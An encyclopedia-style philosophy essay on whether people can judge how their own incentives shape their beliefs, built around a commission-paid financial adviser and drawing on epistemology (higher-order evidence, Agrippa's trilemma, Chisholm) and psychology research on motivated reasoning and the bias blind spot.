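# Judging One's Own Incentives: The Regress of Self-Trust and Whether Anything Stops It

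## The problem of judging one's own incentives

The problem of judging one's own incentives belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. It starts from the familiar observation that what people stand to gain or lose affects what they come to believe. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ask which of their own beliefs these incentives produced. But they have to answer with the same mind, under the same incentives, so whatever they conclude is another belief of the kind they set out to check. Greek sceptics knew a closely related problem, and it turns up again in modern work on probability and rational choice.

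### A sincere adviser

Suppose a financial adviser earns commission on one product, a mutual fund whose managers pick investments to try to beat the market. She sincerely believes that this fund is the best choice for most of her clients, and her own savings are in it. One day she asks herself whether she believes this because of the commission.

The commission is an *incentive*, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on what a person believes or says rather than on whether it is true. Incentives need not be money. The adviser's standing among colleagues who sell the same fund is also an incentive, and so is the comfort of thinking that she has served her clients well for ten years. Her belief is *incentive-robust* if she would still have reached it on the same evidence under different incentives. Her attempt to work out whether it is incentive-robust is an *incentive audit*.

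Real advisers resemble her. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and found that they typically invest their own money as they tell clients to, in expensive, actively managed funds, and do about as badly. In a 2016 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues, the funds held by 3,276 advisers with personal accounts cost an average of 2.43 per cent a year, against 2.36 per cent for their clients' funds. Two findings count against the idea that advisers held costly funds only as a show for clients. Several hundred advisers left the industry during the study, and those who kept their accounts went on favouring actively managed funds. The average adviser would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying the clients' portfolios, which is hard to explain as a show, since a show would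 not require buying worse funds than the clients held.

The draft concludes that advisers have "the wrong beliefs rather than the wrong incentives". This convincingly answers the charge of dishonesty, but it does not answer the adviser's question, because the wrong incentives may have produced the wrong beliefs. Beliefs formed while earning commissions can easily outlast the commissions, so the habits of retired advisers do not show what they would have believed had they never earned any. Linnainmaa and colleagues also point out that people may enter the profession partly because they already believe in active management, in which case the job merely rewarded that belief.

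### Choosing better incentives

In his 2019 essay *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, Oliver Habryka, who worked on the reasoning forum LessWrong, argues that whether people reach correct opinions on important questions depends in large part on whether they are rewarded, financially and socially, for accuracy in that domain. The same person can therefore be very accurate in one field and badly wrong in several others. On this view, rational people differ from others mostly in their skill at getting into situations with good incentives, and much less in their ability to think straight under bad ones. If Habryka is right, the adviser can't correct for bad incentives just by thinking a little harder.

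The essay draws on Habryka's experience of organisations and powerful people and offers no data. In the comments, one reader objected that causation may run the other way, as it may in the adviser study, because people with a given belief may gravitate towards positions that reward it. Another thought the thesis might prove too much, since it seems to imply that people with well-aligned incentives will reliably reason well, though this reader could not think of a clear counterexample. A third cited whistleblowers as evidence that some people's characters hold steady under pressure. Habryka said in the discussion that getting good at designing one's own incentives is probably a necessary step towards having accurate beliefs at all.

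Suppose the adviser takes this seriously and considers moving to a firm where clients pay a flat fee. She would have to judge whether the incentives there are better while still living on commission. A flat fee does not vary with the product, which is a strong point in its favour. But it gives an adviser a reason to believe that clients need advice every year, and commission may bring advice to small savers who would never pay for it directly. She also has more at stake in this judgement than in her opinion of the fund. If she changes her mind about one fund, she can sell another, but if she decides that commission corrupts judgement, she has to rethink her career. Choosing whom to answer to, which Habryka also recommends, requires the same sort of judgement.

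None of this refutes Habryka. Someone might get a good job by luck, become a better judge there, and choose well from then on. And "in large part" allows for some judgement that incentives did not shape. But the adviser cannot start from the advice to seek good incentives, because she first needs some way of recognising them.

### Credence and two kinds of evidence

Most modern work on this problem treats belief as a matter of degree. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A *conditional probability*, written $P(X \mid Y)$, is the probability of X supposing that Y is true. Swapping X and Y can change its value. For example, the probability that the adviser praises a fund, given that she earns commission on it, may be close to 1, while the probability that she earns commission on a fund, given that she praises it, may be much lower.

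The adviser also needs to distinguish evidence about the fund from evidence about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard illustration. A pilot named Aisha works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the thinker feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. The gauges and maps are *first-order evidence* about the fuel. The altitude is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on how well she has handled the first-order evidence but not on how much fuel is in the tank.

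For the adviser, the fund's fees and past returns are first-order evidence and her commission is higher-order evidence. A salaried analyst looking at the same fees and returns would have no reason to worry about the adviser's commission, just as someone reading Aisha's gauges from the ground would have no reason to worry about her oxygen. The adviser should not argue that the fund really is the best, that she concluded it was, and that the commission therefore did not distort her judgment, because Aisha could rule out hypoxia in the same way. Many epistemologists hold that higher-order evidence obliges people to set the suspect reasoning aside while they assess it, which they call Independence. Others object that it cannot be rational to ignore evidence, but without this step the adviser's check on her reasoning would approve every belief she already holds.

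### The regress

So the adviser sets her case for the fund aside and considers her own history. She remembers comparing several funds before she knew what each one paid. She concludes that she would have chosen this one anyway. Now she has a second belief to worry about, and the series goes on:

- B: this fund is the best choice for most of my clients.
- A1: B is incentive-robust. I would have reached it without the commission.
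- A2: A1 is incentive-robust. I would have cleared B even if I had nothing to lose by condemning it.
- A3: A2 is incentive-robust.

Each audit $A_{n+1}$ is the judgement that $A_n$ is incentive-robust. The adviser makes every judgement in this series from within her own situation.

Everyone is fallible, and most people deal with this by checking their beliefs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, describe a man who hears from a neighbour that a poisonous snake has escaped. The neighbour heard it from the police, the police from the director of the zoo, and the director from the curator of the reptile house. The man can keep asking for reasons as long as he likes, but each step at least takes him to someone closer to the snake. When an adviser checks her own incentives, every step relies on her own judgment.

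Suppose the commission did produce B. For B to survive, A1 must wrongly clear it, A2 must wrongly clear A1, and so on. If each audit has a 0.3 chance of such a miss and the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is $0.3^3$, or 0.027, and a few more audits would make it negligible.

Now let the misses have a common cause. Say there is a 0.2 chance that the commission has such a hold on the adviser's thinking that every audit fails, and that otherwise each audit misses independently with probability 0.125. A single audit still misses 30 per cent of the time, exactly as before. But the chance that $n$ audits in a row all miss is now

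$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^n$$

For three audits that comes to about 0.202, more than seven times the independent figure, and no number of audits can bring it below 0.2. Suppose also that the adviser began with a credence of 0.5 that the commission produced B, and that an incentive-robust belief always passes. One clean audit lowers that credence to 0.23, three lower it to 0.17, and a thousand would still leave it at 0.17. If the misses were independent, three clean audits would lower it to 0.03.

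The result here depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.2, which the adviser has no obvious way to learn. Her estimate of how strongly the commission influences her is itself a judgement about her incentives. The influence may weaken further up the series, since nobody pays her for believing A3, but A3 protects A2, which protects A1, which protects her income. Psychologists have also found that people are poor at spotting bias in themselves.

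### Agrippa's trilemma

*Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* credits the term "higher-order evidence" to papers that the philosopher Thomas Kelly published in 2005 and 2010, and links the underlying worry to ancient and modern scepticism. The ancient version is in Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to suspension of judgement. Scholars usually credit them to Agrippa, an obscure figure who probably lived in the first century AD. Three of the modes form what philosophers now call Agrippa's trilemma. If you keep asking someone for the reason behind each reason they give, either the reasons never end, or they come round in a circle, or the person stops at a claim for which they give no reason.

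The adviser could try to keep giving reasons for ever. Few philosophers took this option, called infinitism, seriously until Peter Klein began to defend it around 2000. Klein argued that good reasoning must avoid both circles and arbitrary stops, and that only an endless chain of available reasons does so. Atkinson and Peijnenburg think the standard objections to such chains are weaker than they look. But an endless supply of reasons would not reassure the adviser much if the commission helped to produce all of them.

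Or she could argue in a circle, saying that her audit is sound because she is a good judge of funds, and that she is a good judge of funds because her audit cleared her. This simple version is hopeless. Coherentists defend a more careful one, in which beliefs are supported by the whole system they fit into, and a single loop is a degenerate case. Bertrand Russell's classic objection is that falsehoods can fit together too. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but the claim that he was hanged for murder would fit into a suitable set of other falsehoods. The adviser has a further reason not to be reassured by coherence, because a single pressure on her beliefs about funds, fees and clients would tend to make them agree whether or not they were true.

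The remaining option is to stop, perhaps at A2, where she might say that she has looked hard enough. If she has a reason for stopping there, she has not really stopped. If she has no reason, she could just as well have stopped at B. Aristotle nevertheless thought that stopping was right, since people understand some things without demonstration and every demonstration has to start somewhere. Foundationalists still agree, but they need to give the adviser a *secure starting point*, which is a judgement that she may rely on without first getting support from another judgement open to the same doubt.

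Sextus and the other Pyrrhonian sceptics accepted none of the three options. They recommended suspending judgement and living by appearances, custom and natural inclination. This has some appeal as a way of life, but it is poor guidance for this adviser, because her office's custom and her own inclination are both to sell the fund.

### The problem of the criterion

The trilemma is about how far a chain of reasons must go, while Roderick Chisholm was more concerned with where to begin. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) borrows Descartes' example of a person sorting good apples from bad. This is easy with apples, because people already know how a bad one looks and tastes. To sort good beliefs from bad ones, they need a method. But methods can also be good or bad, and choosing between them takes another method, which raises the same problem. Chisholm reduces the difficulty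 to two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? Answering either seems to require answering the other first. The adviser's versions would be "Which of my beliefs are incentive-robust?" and "How can I tell?"

*Methodists*, in Chisholm's sense, start with the second question. They adopt a rule and use it to sort beliefs, as John Locke did in requiring beliefs to derive from sense experience. The adviser might adopt the rule that she should reject any belief that pays her. Chisholm objects that such rules are sweeping and arbitrary, and that Locke's rule, as David Hume applied it, rejected good beliefs along with bad ones. The adviser's rule would do the same. A mechanic who followed it would have to reject the true belief that worn brakes are dangerous, because the mechanic earns money from it.

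*Particularists* start with clear cases and work out the rules from those. Chisholm sides with them, along with Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore, and trusts the senses and memory unless something about a particular occasion gives grounds for suspicion. On this view, the adviser can trust her reading of the fee on the fund's price list, and her addition, because nothing casts doubt on them. But she can't extend the same trust to her verdict on the fund, because the commission gives grounds for suspicion.

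Chisholm did not claim to have escaped the circle, and wrote that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The sceptic also begs it, by assuming that neither question can be answered independently of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* raises a stronger objection to particularism than its failure to persuade opponents, which is that the particularist's starting cases are unsupported assumptions. It also describes responses that Chisholm left out, including reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises cases and rules against each other until they form the best overall explanation. This suits the adviser better than a rigid rule would, provided that the commission has not biased both the cases and the rules in the same direction.

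### Three separate questions

Arguments about the adviser easily run together three questions that can have different answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* contrasts two cases. A doctor who settles on a diagnosis and then hears that she has not slept for 36 hours should lose some confidence and check her work. But a person who hears from a smirking practical joker that there was a hallucinogen in their coffee may carry on as before. The mere possibility of distortion is easy to raise, so to judge whether her doubt is warranted, the adviser needs to know whether a commission is more like the lost sleep or the joke, and how much confidence she should lose because of it.

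It may be incoherent for the adviser to doubt her own judgement, though doubting a colleague's raises no logical difficulty. When she doubts her own, she relies on the judgement she is doubting, and if she doubts all her reasoning, that includes the reasoning that led her to doubt. The evidence could therefore strongly support a doubt that she cannot consistently hold.

The series of audits might end at a secure starting point. If she finds none, her credence might still settle at some level as she does more audits, and she could then act on it without finishing the series.

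## How incentives bend belief and why introspection misses it

The adviser cannot decide to believe in the fund just because it pays her. If someone offered her a thousand pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain, she would want the money but still believe that it is in France. Philosophy Talk's *What are Crony Beliefs?* raises this puzzle about self-serving beliefs in general, asking whether anyone can form a belief because they want to have it. The usual answer is that they can, but only indirectly, by gathering or weighing evidence in a way slanted by what they want to believe, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*.

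### From a wish to a conclusion

The classic account of motivated reasoning is a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. The philosopher Alex Worsnip draws on it in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* to explain how a desire can shape a belief while the believer feels she is only following the evidence.

If the adviser wants to go on believing in her fund, the bias can start with what she reads. She keeps up with the fund manager's letters and talks to colleagues who sell the same product, but she never gets round to the research comparing managed funds with cheap ones that track the market. The bias can also affect how she weighs what she finds, so that she credits a good year to the manager's skill and blames a bad year on the market. She may even mistake which way a piece of evidence points. High fees count against a fund, but she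 can take them as a sign that its managers are worth paying for. She then forms her belief in the normal way, by going with the evidence as it now looks to her.

Her desire therefore influenced her reasoning before the moment when she remembers making up her mind. When she looks back, she finds reasons and a conclusion that fits them. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity". She also expects her reasons to convince a neutral listener, because they convinced her.

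Worsnip imagines a Supreme Court justice who believes judges should follow a statute's original meaning, whatever their politics, but whose readings of that meaning keep matching her own politics. She could give a learned defence of each ruling. A well-informed person who wants to reach a conclusion has more material to work with than an ignorant one, and can discard the weak arguments. So the quality of her case for any single ruling is weak evidence of whether her politics produced it. The run of convenient rulings is much stronger evidence, since honest readings would have to match her politics by coincidence every time.

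The incentive audit can miss selective reading because its test for an incentive-robust belief changes the incentives but keeps the evidence the same. Suppose the adviser weighed everything she read fairly, but read only what favoured the fund. A salaried analyst who had read the same material might well agree with her. Her belief would then pass the test, although it would not have survived a fair search. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be irrational. Worsnip cites Thomas Kelly's view that what evidence to gather is a practical question rather than one about reasonable belief, and others who reject that view. Either way, the adviser needs to ask what evidence she would have read without the commission, as well as how she would have judged it.

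### Why minds might work this way

It is odd that a mind should mislead its owner. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain it by treating beliefs as things with benefits and costs. A flattering belief is pleasant to hold, and a confident one can help a person to persevere or to win others over. Against this, people who act on false beliefs make expensive mistakes. Suppose, as a toy version of the idea, that shifting a belief by an amount $d$ away from what the evidence supports brings a benefit of $bd$ and an expected cost of $kd^2$. The most profitable shift is then

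$$d = \frac{b}{2k}$$

and making errors ten times as costly would cut it to a tenth. Nobody has to do this sum consciously. But if something like it is right, people should deceive themselves most where being wrong costs them least.

Often the benefit comes from other people. The philosopher Daniel Williams calls belief "socially adaptive" when it responds to the rewards and punishments a person can expect from their group. *Crony Beliefs*, a 2016 essay by Kevin Simler on Melting Asphalt, makes a similar case by comparing beliefs to employees. Most employees keep their jobs by being good at them. But in a town where the council punishes firms that refuse to hire officials' relatives, a sensible firm will hire the mayor's nephew and overlook his mistakes. Simler calls beliefs we hold because they guide action *merit beliefs*, and those we hold because they please other people *crony beliefs*.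 Many beliefs serve both purposes to some degree.

Simler thinks crony beliefs tend to have recognizable signs. They have little practical use, and people who hold them like to advertise them, are too confident in them, get angry when challenged and are reluctant to bet on them. The adviser shows some of these signs but not others. She has already bet on her belief, because her own savings are in the fund. If the commission produced that belief, a test of sincerity will not reveal the commission's influence, because she is willing to lose money on what she believes.

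The essay's most provocative example is climate change. Simler argues that anyone who isn't radically uncertain about it holds a crony belief, whichever side they take. Almost nobody's personal fortunes depend on being right about the climate, but friends and colleagues constantly judge people for what they say about it. Careful research and sincerity don't answer the charge, which is about how the belief is rewarded, not whether it is true. That is correct on Simler's definition, but it limits what the charge can establish. A climate scientist's neighbours may admire her for a belief she would have reached on the same evidence even if they hated her for it, and her belief would then be both socially rewarded and incentive-robust.

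Simler offers, without much confidence, the wider hypothesis that social incentives are the root of all our biggest thinking errors. The experimental evidence supports a narrower claim.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

Among real advisers, it is hard to tell whether the job shaped their beliefs or their beliefs led them to the job. Assigning the incentive at random separates the two, and competitive debating does this routinely. The organisers announce a motion, randomly assign speakers to a side, and give them 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. The judges then reward them for being persuasive, regardless of which side is right.

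In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, covering 19 motions. Just before each debate, they asked the speakers how likely it was that a factual statement was true, where the statement would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, for example, one statement concerned how many British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. They also asked which side would win most of the other debates on the same motion, so that speakers' confidence in their own ability would not affect the answer.

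At the start of the tournament, the people who would later argue for and against a motion held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' factual beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, and their predictions of who would win in the other rooms differed by 5.9 points. Speakers also divided money between charities, some of which favoured one side of the motion, but the two sides' allocations did not reliably differ until after the debate.

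An hour of hearing the other side did not close these gaps. Afterwards the sides were 5.1 points apart on the facts and 7.9 points apart on the other rooms, and neither change was statistically significant. The speakers had been listening, since at the online tournaments they could now list 3.5 arguments for the opposing side on average, up from 2.8. On the second day, about 80 per cent of the post-debate gap on the facts remained.

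Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation. Speakers look for arguments on their own side, then fail to allow for this when they judge how strong that side is. This is selective search, except that everyone in the room knows it has just happened. Debaters with more years of experience showed about half as much bias on the facts, but just as much about which side would win elsewhere. The tournament judges, who know debating well, predicted the bias in advance and somewhat overestimated it on the facts, which suggests that the debating community is aware of the effect even though its members still show it.

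Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, which fits the idea that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. But someone who already agrees with a position has probably also thought more about the arguments for it, so the higher scores might have nothing to do with conviction.

These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely answers spread) for each of the two beliefs and much less for the charities. Averaged over all three, the effect was 21 per cent of the average in seven earlier experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues collected. They suspect that the difference arises partly because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers pick topics that lend themselves to bias.

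In one of those earlier experiments, which is close to the adviser's case, Chen and Gesche (2017) had 99 people advise others on investments. Those who earned a commission for recommending a product were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. In another, Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people argue a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who knew their sides before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who found out afterwards, which means that much of the slant must arise during the reading. Other researchers who repeated that experiment exactly found the same effect at about half its original size.

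### Paying people to be right

If beliefs bend because error is cheap, then paying for accuracy should straighten them. Schwardmann and colleagues tested this at their two online tournaments by varying the prize for a good answer between 5 and 50 euros. A speaker who gave a statement a probability of $r$ per cent would win the prize with probability

$$w = 1 - \left(R - \frac{r}{100}\right)^2$$

where $R$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Under this rule people do best by reporting the credence they actually have.

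The two sides were 7.5 points apart on the facts with the small prize and 8.1 points apart with the large one. On the other rooms the gap fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers describe self-persuasion as robust to a tenfold increase in pay, which slightly overstates the result. Their margin of error on the factual question is consistent with the larger prize having reduced the bias by up to about 5 points, but not with a cut to a tenth, as in the toy model, though losing the prize was never the only consequence of a mistake.

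A more serious difficulty is that misreporting a belief loses people little money, even when the prize is ten times larger. Under this rule, a person whose credence ought to be $p$ but who reports $q$ lowers their chance of winning by $(q-p)^2$. For an error of 7 percentage points that is 0.0049, which is worth about 25 cents when the prize is 50 euros and about 2 cents when it is 5. Schwardmann and colleagues put the real loss higher, at 2 euros and 19 cents, by comparing the debaters with tournament judges who had no side to argue, though the judges may simply have known more. Even 2 euros is a weak reason for someone to rethink a position they are about to defend in public.

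Results from other experiments are mixed. Schwardmann and colleagues cite one, by Zimmermann in 2020, in which higher stakes reduced motivated belief, and two by other researchers in which they did not. Part of the explanation may be that payment works much better against pretence than against sincere error. A debater who was only pretending for the researchers would stop for 50 euros, but one who sincerely believes the convenient fact will report it and expect to be paid. Payment can help him only if it makes him recheck his reasoning, and he has no particular reason to think anything is wrong with it. The Canadian advisers carried on even though their beliefs were losing them their own money.

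### The bias blind spot

He suspects nothing, though he very likely knows that people talk themselves into things. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross reported that people readily accept that such biases exist but think they are less biased than others. The researchers gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75.

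Stanford students may have reason to think that they reason better than average. So the following year 30 students compared themselves with their own classmates, and the gap shrank to 5.05 for themselves against 5.85 for their classmates. It was statistically reliable for only four of the eight individual biases. These students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or overoptimistic planning. People eventually notice that they have put off an essay, but they may never notice that they read a newspaper unfairly.

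A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, covered more biases. The travellers said they were less prone than their fellow passengers to biases that people seldom catch in themselves, but not to those that people usually notice eventually. This is what we would expect if people search their own minds for bias, find no trace and conclude that there is none. But the biases that people seldom catch also tended to be the more embarrassing ones, so the survey can't show whether the result comes from the limits of introspection or from vanity. Pronin and colleagues thought both contributed.

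They also confronted people directly. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits such as dependability and selfishness. The students then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and were asked how accurate their ratings had been. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. Some of them were presumably right, since about half of any group is above its middle. But that would still leave roughly 34 of the 79 who were wrong, and only 19 admitted to overrating themselves.

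In a final study, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence". One student in each pair, picked at random, was told they had done well, and the other that they had done badly. Those who had "succeeded" thought it was a better test. Both then learned about self-serving bias and saw each other's ratings. In the 15 pairs that had shown the bias, people thought the score had influenced their partner (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than themselves (3.57). This design is more telling than the surveys because people compared themselves with a particular partner whose ratings they had seen. But the study was small, and answers to a second question, about "self-protective" tendencies, showed no reliable difference.

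Doctors show a similar pattern with an incentive much like the adviser's. In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed 105 trainee doctors at an American university hospital about gifts and promotions from drug companies. Sixty-one per cent said these did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought other doctors were equally unaffected. The survey did not look at their prescriptions, so we can't tell from it which doctors were mistaken.

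The basic result has held up well. A team led by Chandrashekar replicated it in 2021 in preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, then found it in two experiments with 1,057 people, for every bias they asked about.

The cause of the blind spot is much less settled. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gave two main reasons besides vanity. People rely heavily on introspection when judging themselves, although bias mostly operates outside awareness. They also assume that they see reality directly, so anyone who disagrees looks biased. The second experiment by Mandel and colleagues gave only weak support to the first explanation. An earlier study had found that people use introspection to judge themselves and general behaviour to judge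 others. In the newer experiment, people said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though less so for themselves. Reliance on introspection explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the blind spot.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires are partly responsible. If a researcher says that people in general show some bias and then asks about the average person, the polite and sensible answer is that the average person shows it. Participants can accept the researcher's statement without concluding anything about themselves. Consistent with this, 74 per cent of participants in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale, but only 50 per cent rated themselves there, and the self-ratings varied more. But self-ratings would vary more anyway, because each participant is describing a different person. The wording also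 cannot easily explain the students who disagreed about their partners' answers. It probably inflates the survey results without explaining the whole effect.

### Whether intelligence helps

The adviser's intelligence may not help her notice her own bias. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots, and that people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves.

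Smart people are not more biased on the whole, although a *New Yorker* article drew that conclusion from this result. A LessWrong post on the subject, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, quotes West and colleagues' own statement that most biases weaken as ability rises. But the gap between how people see themselves and how they see others does not shrink. Able people might still claim less bias because they have less, so Mandel and colleagues tested this by giving people reasoning tasks along with an ability test. Ability and the blind spot were again correlated, though weakly (0.20 in both experiments), and differences in actual bias did not explain the correlation.

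For the adviser, the most relevant exception is *myside bias*, the tendency to find and favour arguments for one's own position. Stanovich (2013) reviewed research on it and concluded that its size has very little to do with intelligence. Intelligent people avoid many logical errors that others make, but they argue about as one-sidedly as anyone else. The Melting Asphalt essay gives a possible reason. If a person's friends keep rewarding a belief, better critical skills don't remove the reward, and the person may use those skills to defend the belief.

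### Biased research on bias

The people who gathered this evidence have incentives too. A psychologist who discovers a new bias can publish the finding and become known for it more easily than one who looks for a bias and finds nothing. Mugg and Khalidi (2021), in *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*, argue that research of this kind can run into a paradox. Suppose a team's only reason to believe in a bias is its own study, which it ran under the conditions in which that bias operates. If the bias is real, it probably distorted the study, so the team should stop relying on the study. But if the team rejects the study *because* the bias distorted it, the team has accepted that the bias is real and now seems to have a reason to believe in it after all.

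According to the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who lack a skill also fail to notice that they lack it. In one study, 95 first-year medical students performed a resuscitation exercise. An examiner failed 36 of them, but only three thought they had failed. Critics have argued that the usual evidence for the effect is largely a statistical artefact. David Dunning replied that these critics were accusing him of being incompetent without knowing it, which would make him an example of the effect. Mugg and Khalidi think the critics can avoid this implication by saying that Dunning and his co-author made an ordinary statistical mistake, which can be explained without a bias.

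People can also escape the regress when the dispute is over how widespread a bias is. William Brewer, a psychologist who studied how scientists' theories influence their observations, later admitted that he had been eager to find examples of this and had emphasised the harmful ones. His eagerness gives us reason to doubt how common the effect is in the history of science, but little reason to doubt that it exists, since his admission describes a case of it.

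Mugg and Khalidi see no escape in two other cases. One is the "bias bias", Gerd Gigerenzer's name for psychologists' tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no error at all. Gigerenzer is himself a psychologist attributing a systematic bias to people, so if psychologists do this too readily, he may be doing it too, which would give us less reason to believe him.

Mugg and Khalidi do not think that any of this undermines the whole field. They expect the paradox only where a bias can affect scientific reasoning, is hard to avoid, and arises in conditions like those of the research. Motivated reasoning plausibly meets all three criteria. But it also resembles Brewer's case, which matters because the researchers' own bias need not cancel the evidence that the bias exists. Suppose the credence that the bias exists starts at 0.5, and that a study has a 0.9 chance of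 reporting the bias if it exists, partly because the researchers are subject to it themselves. If the bias doesn't exist, it cannot have distorted the study, and only some other error could produce a positive report. If the chance of that is 0.1, a positive report raises the credence to 0.9. The report still leaves open whether the bias exists in the people being studied.

Other errors do more damage. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, published reports of a bias that doesn't exist become more common. If the chance of such a report rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the same positive result raises the credence only to 0.64. Preregistration and exact replication bring that chance back down. Random assignment helps in another way, because wishful thinking by Schwardmann and colleagues could not affect which side each debater argued.

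Applying these findings to the research that produced them weakens the evidence without defeating it, mostly by making the size of the effect less certain. Size has also been the least stable part of the results. The courtroom effect halved when the study was repeated, and the debaters showed about a fifth of the average laboratory effect. The adviser can be fairly sure that commissions can change sincere beliefs without the believer noticing, but much less sure how far her own belief has changed. A gap of 7 points between two groups of debaters could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a great deal, and she could not tell by introspection how susceptible she is.

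## Whether a convenient belief deserves less confidence

Worsnip argues that the adviser should lose some confidence in the fund if her commission may have changed her belief about it. This isn't obvious, because the commission has no effect on next year's returns, and a good case for the fund would be just as good if nobody paid her.

### From convenience to doubt

One of Worsnip's cases is Connor, a billionaire interested in economic policy who has come to believe that taxing income is theft. He is sincere, his arguments are fairly sophisticated, and he thinks they should persuade people who have no fortune to protect. His belief is convenient in two ways. If it is true, he never has to choose between justice and his money. Whether or not it is true, he is more comfortable holding it, because he would think less of himself if he campaigned for lower taxes while believing that justice required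 higher ones.

Worsnip's argument has three premises:

1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is at least some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is at least some evidence that the belief is irrational.
3. People who get evidence that one of their beliefs is irrational should become less confident in it.

Together these imply that Connor should be less confident that taxation is theft, and the adviser less confident in her fund.

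The first premise rests partly on the same point about coincidence that underlies the suspicion of the Supreme Court justice. It also rests on evidence that motivated reasoning is common across the political spectrum, among educated people as well as others.

The second premise has exceptions. Suppose Connor's wishes make him accept every argument on one side and reject every argument on the other, and the arguments he accepts happen to be decisive. He then believes what the evidence supports, and he believes it because of those arguments, so it is hard to say what is wrong with his belief. Worsnip allows that he may be rational. But Connor can't tell this lucky case from ordinary motivated reasoning, so for him a sign that his reasoning is motivated is still a sign that he is irrational.

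Philosophers disagree most about the third premise, although it requires less than it might seem to. Connor could go from a credence of 0.95 to 0.85 and still believe that taxation is theft.

### Causes that do no harm

Many beliefs have causes unrelated to whether they are true. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the grounds for a belief from its other causes, and doubts that the other causes matter as much as people think. If White had never studied philosophy, he would not believe that David Hume was born in 1711. His education has no bearing on when Hume was born, yet nobody thinks he should doubt the date. The same reasoning makes it unclear why Connor's wealth should count against his view of taxation.

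Worsnip replies that a belief's cause is a problem when it suggests bad reasoning, not simply when it is irrelevant. A financial stake in a conclusion suggests that someone may have reasoned badly about it, whereas a philosophy degree doesn't suggest bad reasoning about Hume's dates.

White also compares disagreement that is scattered at random through the population with disagreement that lines up with people's backgrounds or interests. White thinks the second kind gives nobody more reason to lose confidence, because in both cases the troubling fact is the disagreement itself. Worsnip disagrees, arguing that random disagreement shows at most that one side has reasoned badly. If rich people mostly oppose a tax and poor people mostly support it, motivated reasoning has probably affected both sides, so people on each side have reason to suspect their own reasoning.

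White concedes that you should lose confidence in a moral belief if you learn that a coin flip inside your head settled it, because in that case you weren't engaged in moral reasoning at all. Worsnip then changes the example so that the coin flip sets off a process of reasoning, perhaps even the best available reasoning for whichever side comes up. You are now reasoning, and you could defend your view impressively, but the discovery seems just as disturbing. This is Worsnip's most persuasive reply, because it matches the adviser's fear that her commission determined her conclusion and she then used her intelligence to argue for it.

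### Whether only the evidence counts

Some philosophers reject the third premise. They hold that people should keep a convenient belief if and only if the first-order evidence actually supports it, and that its convenience makes no difference.

In *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, Tal defends this view with a dilemma. Suppose the adviser gets information suggesting that her belief in the fund is irrational. If her belief is in fact rational, the information is misleading. If it is irrational, the fees and past returns already required her to change it, so the information is superfluous. She may not know which case she is in, but she knows she is in one of them. The information could therefore change what she ought to believe only by misleading her, and Tal concludes that she should disregard it.

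Tal compares the adviser to a traveller who has a duty to reach Rome and has directions she knows are accurate and easy to follow. Someone offers her a second set, which leads either to Rome by a quicker route or to some random place. She can use only one set, and she clearly ought to keep the first. The adviser's original evidence is supposed to be like the first set of directions.

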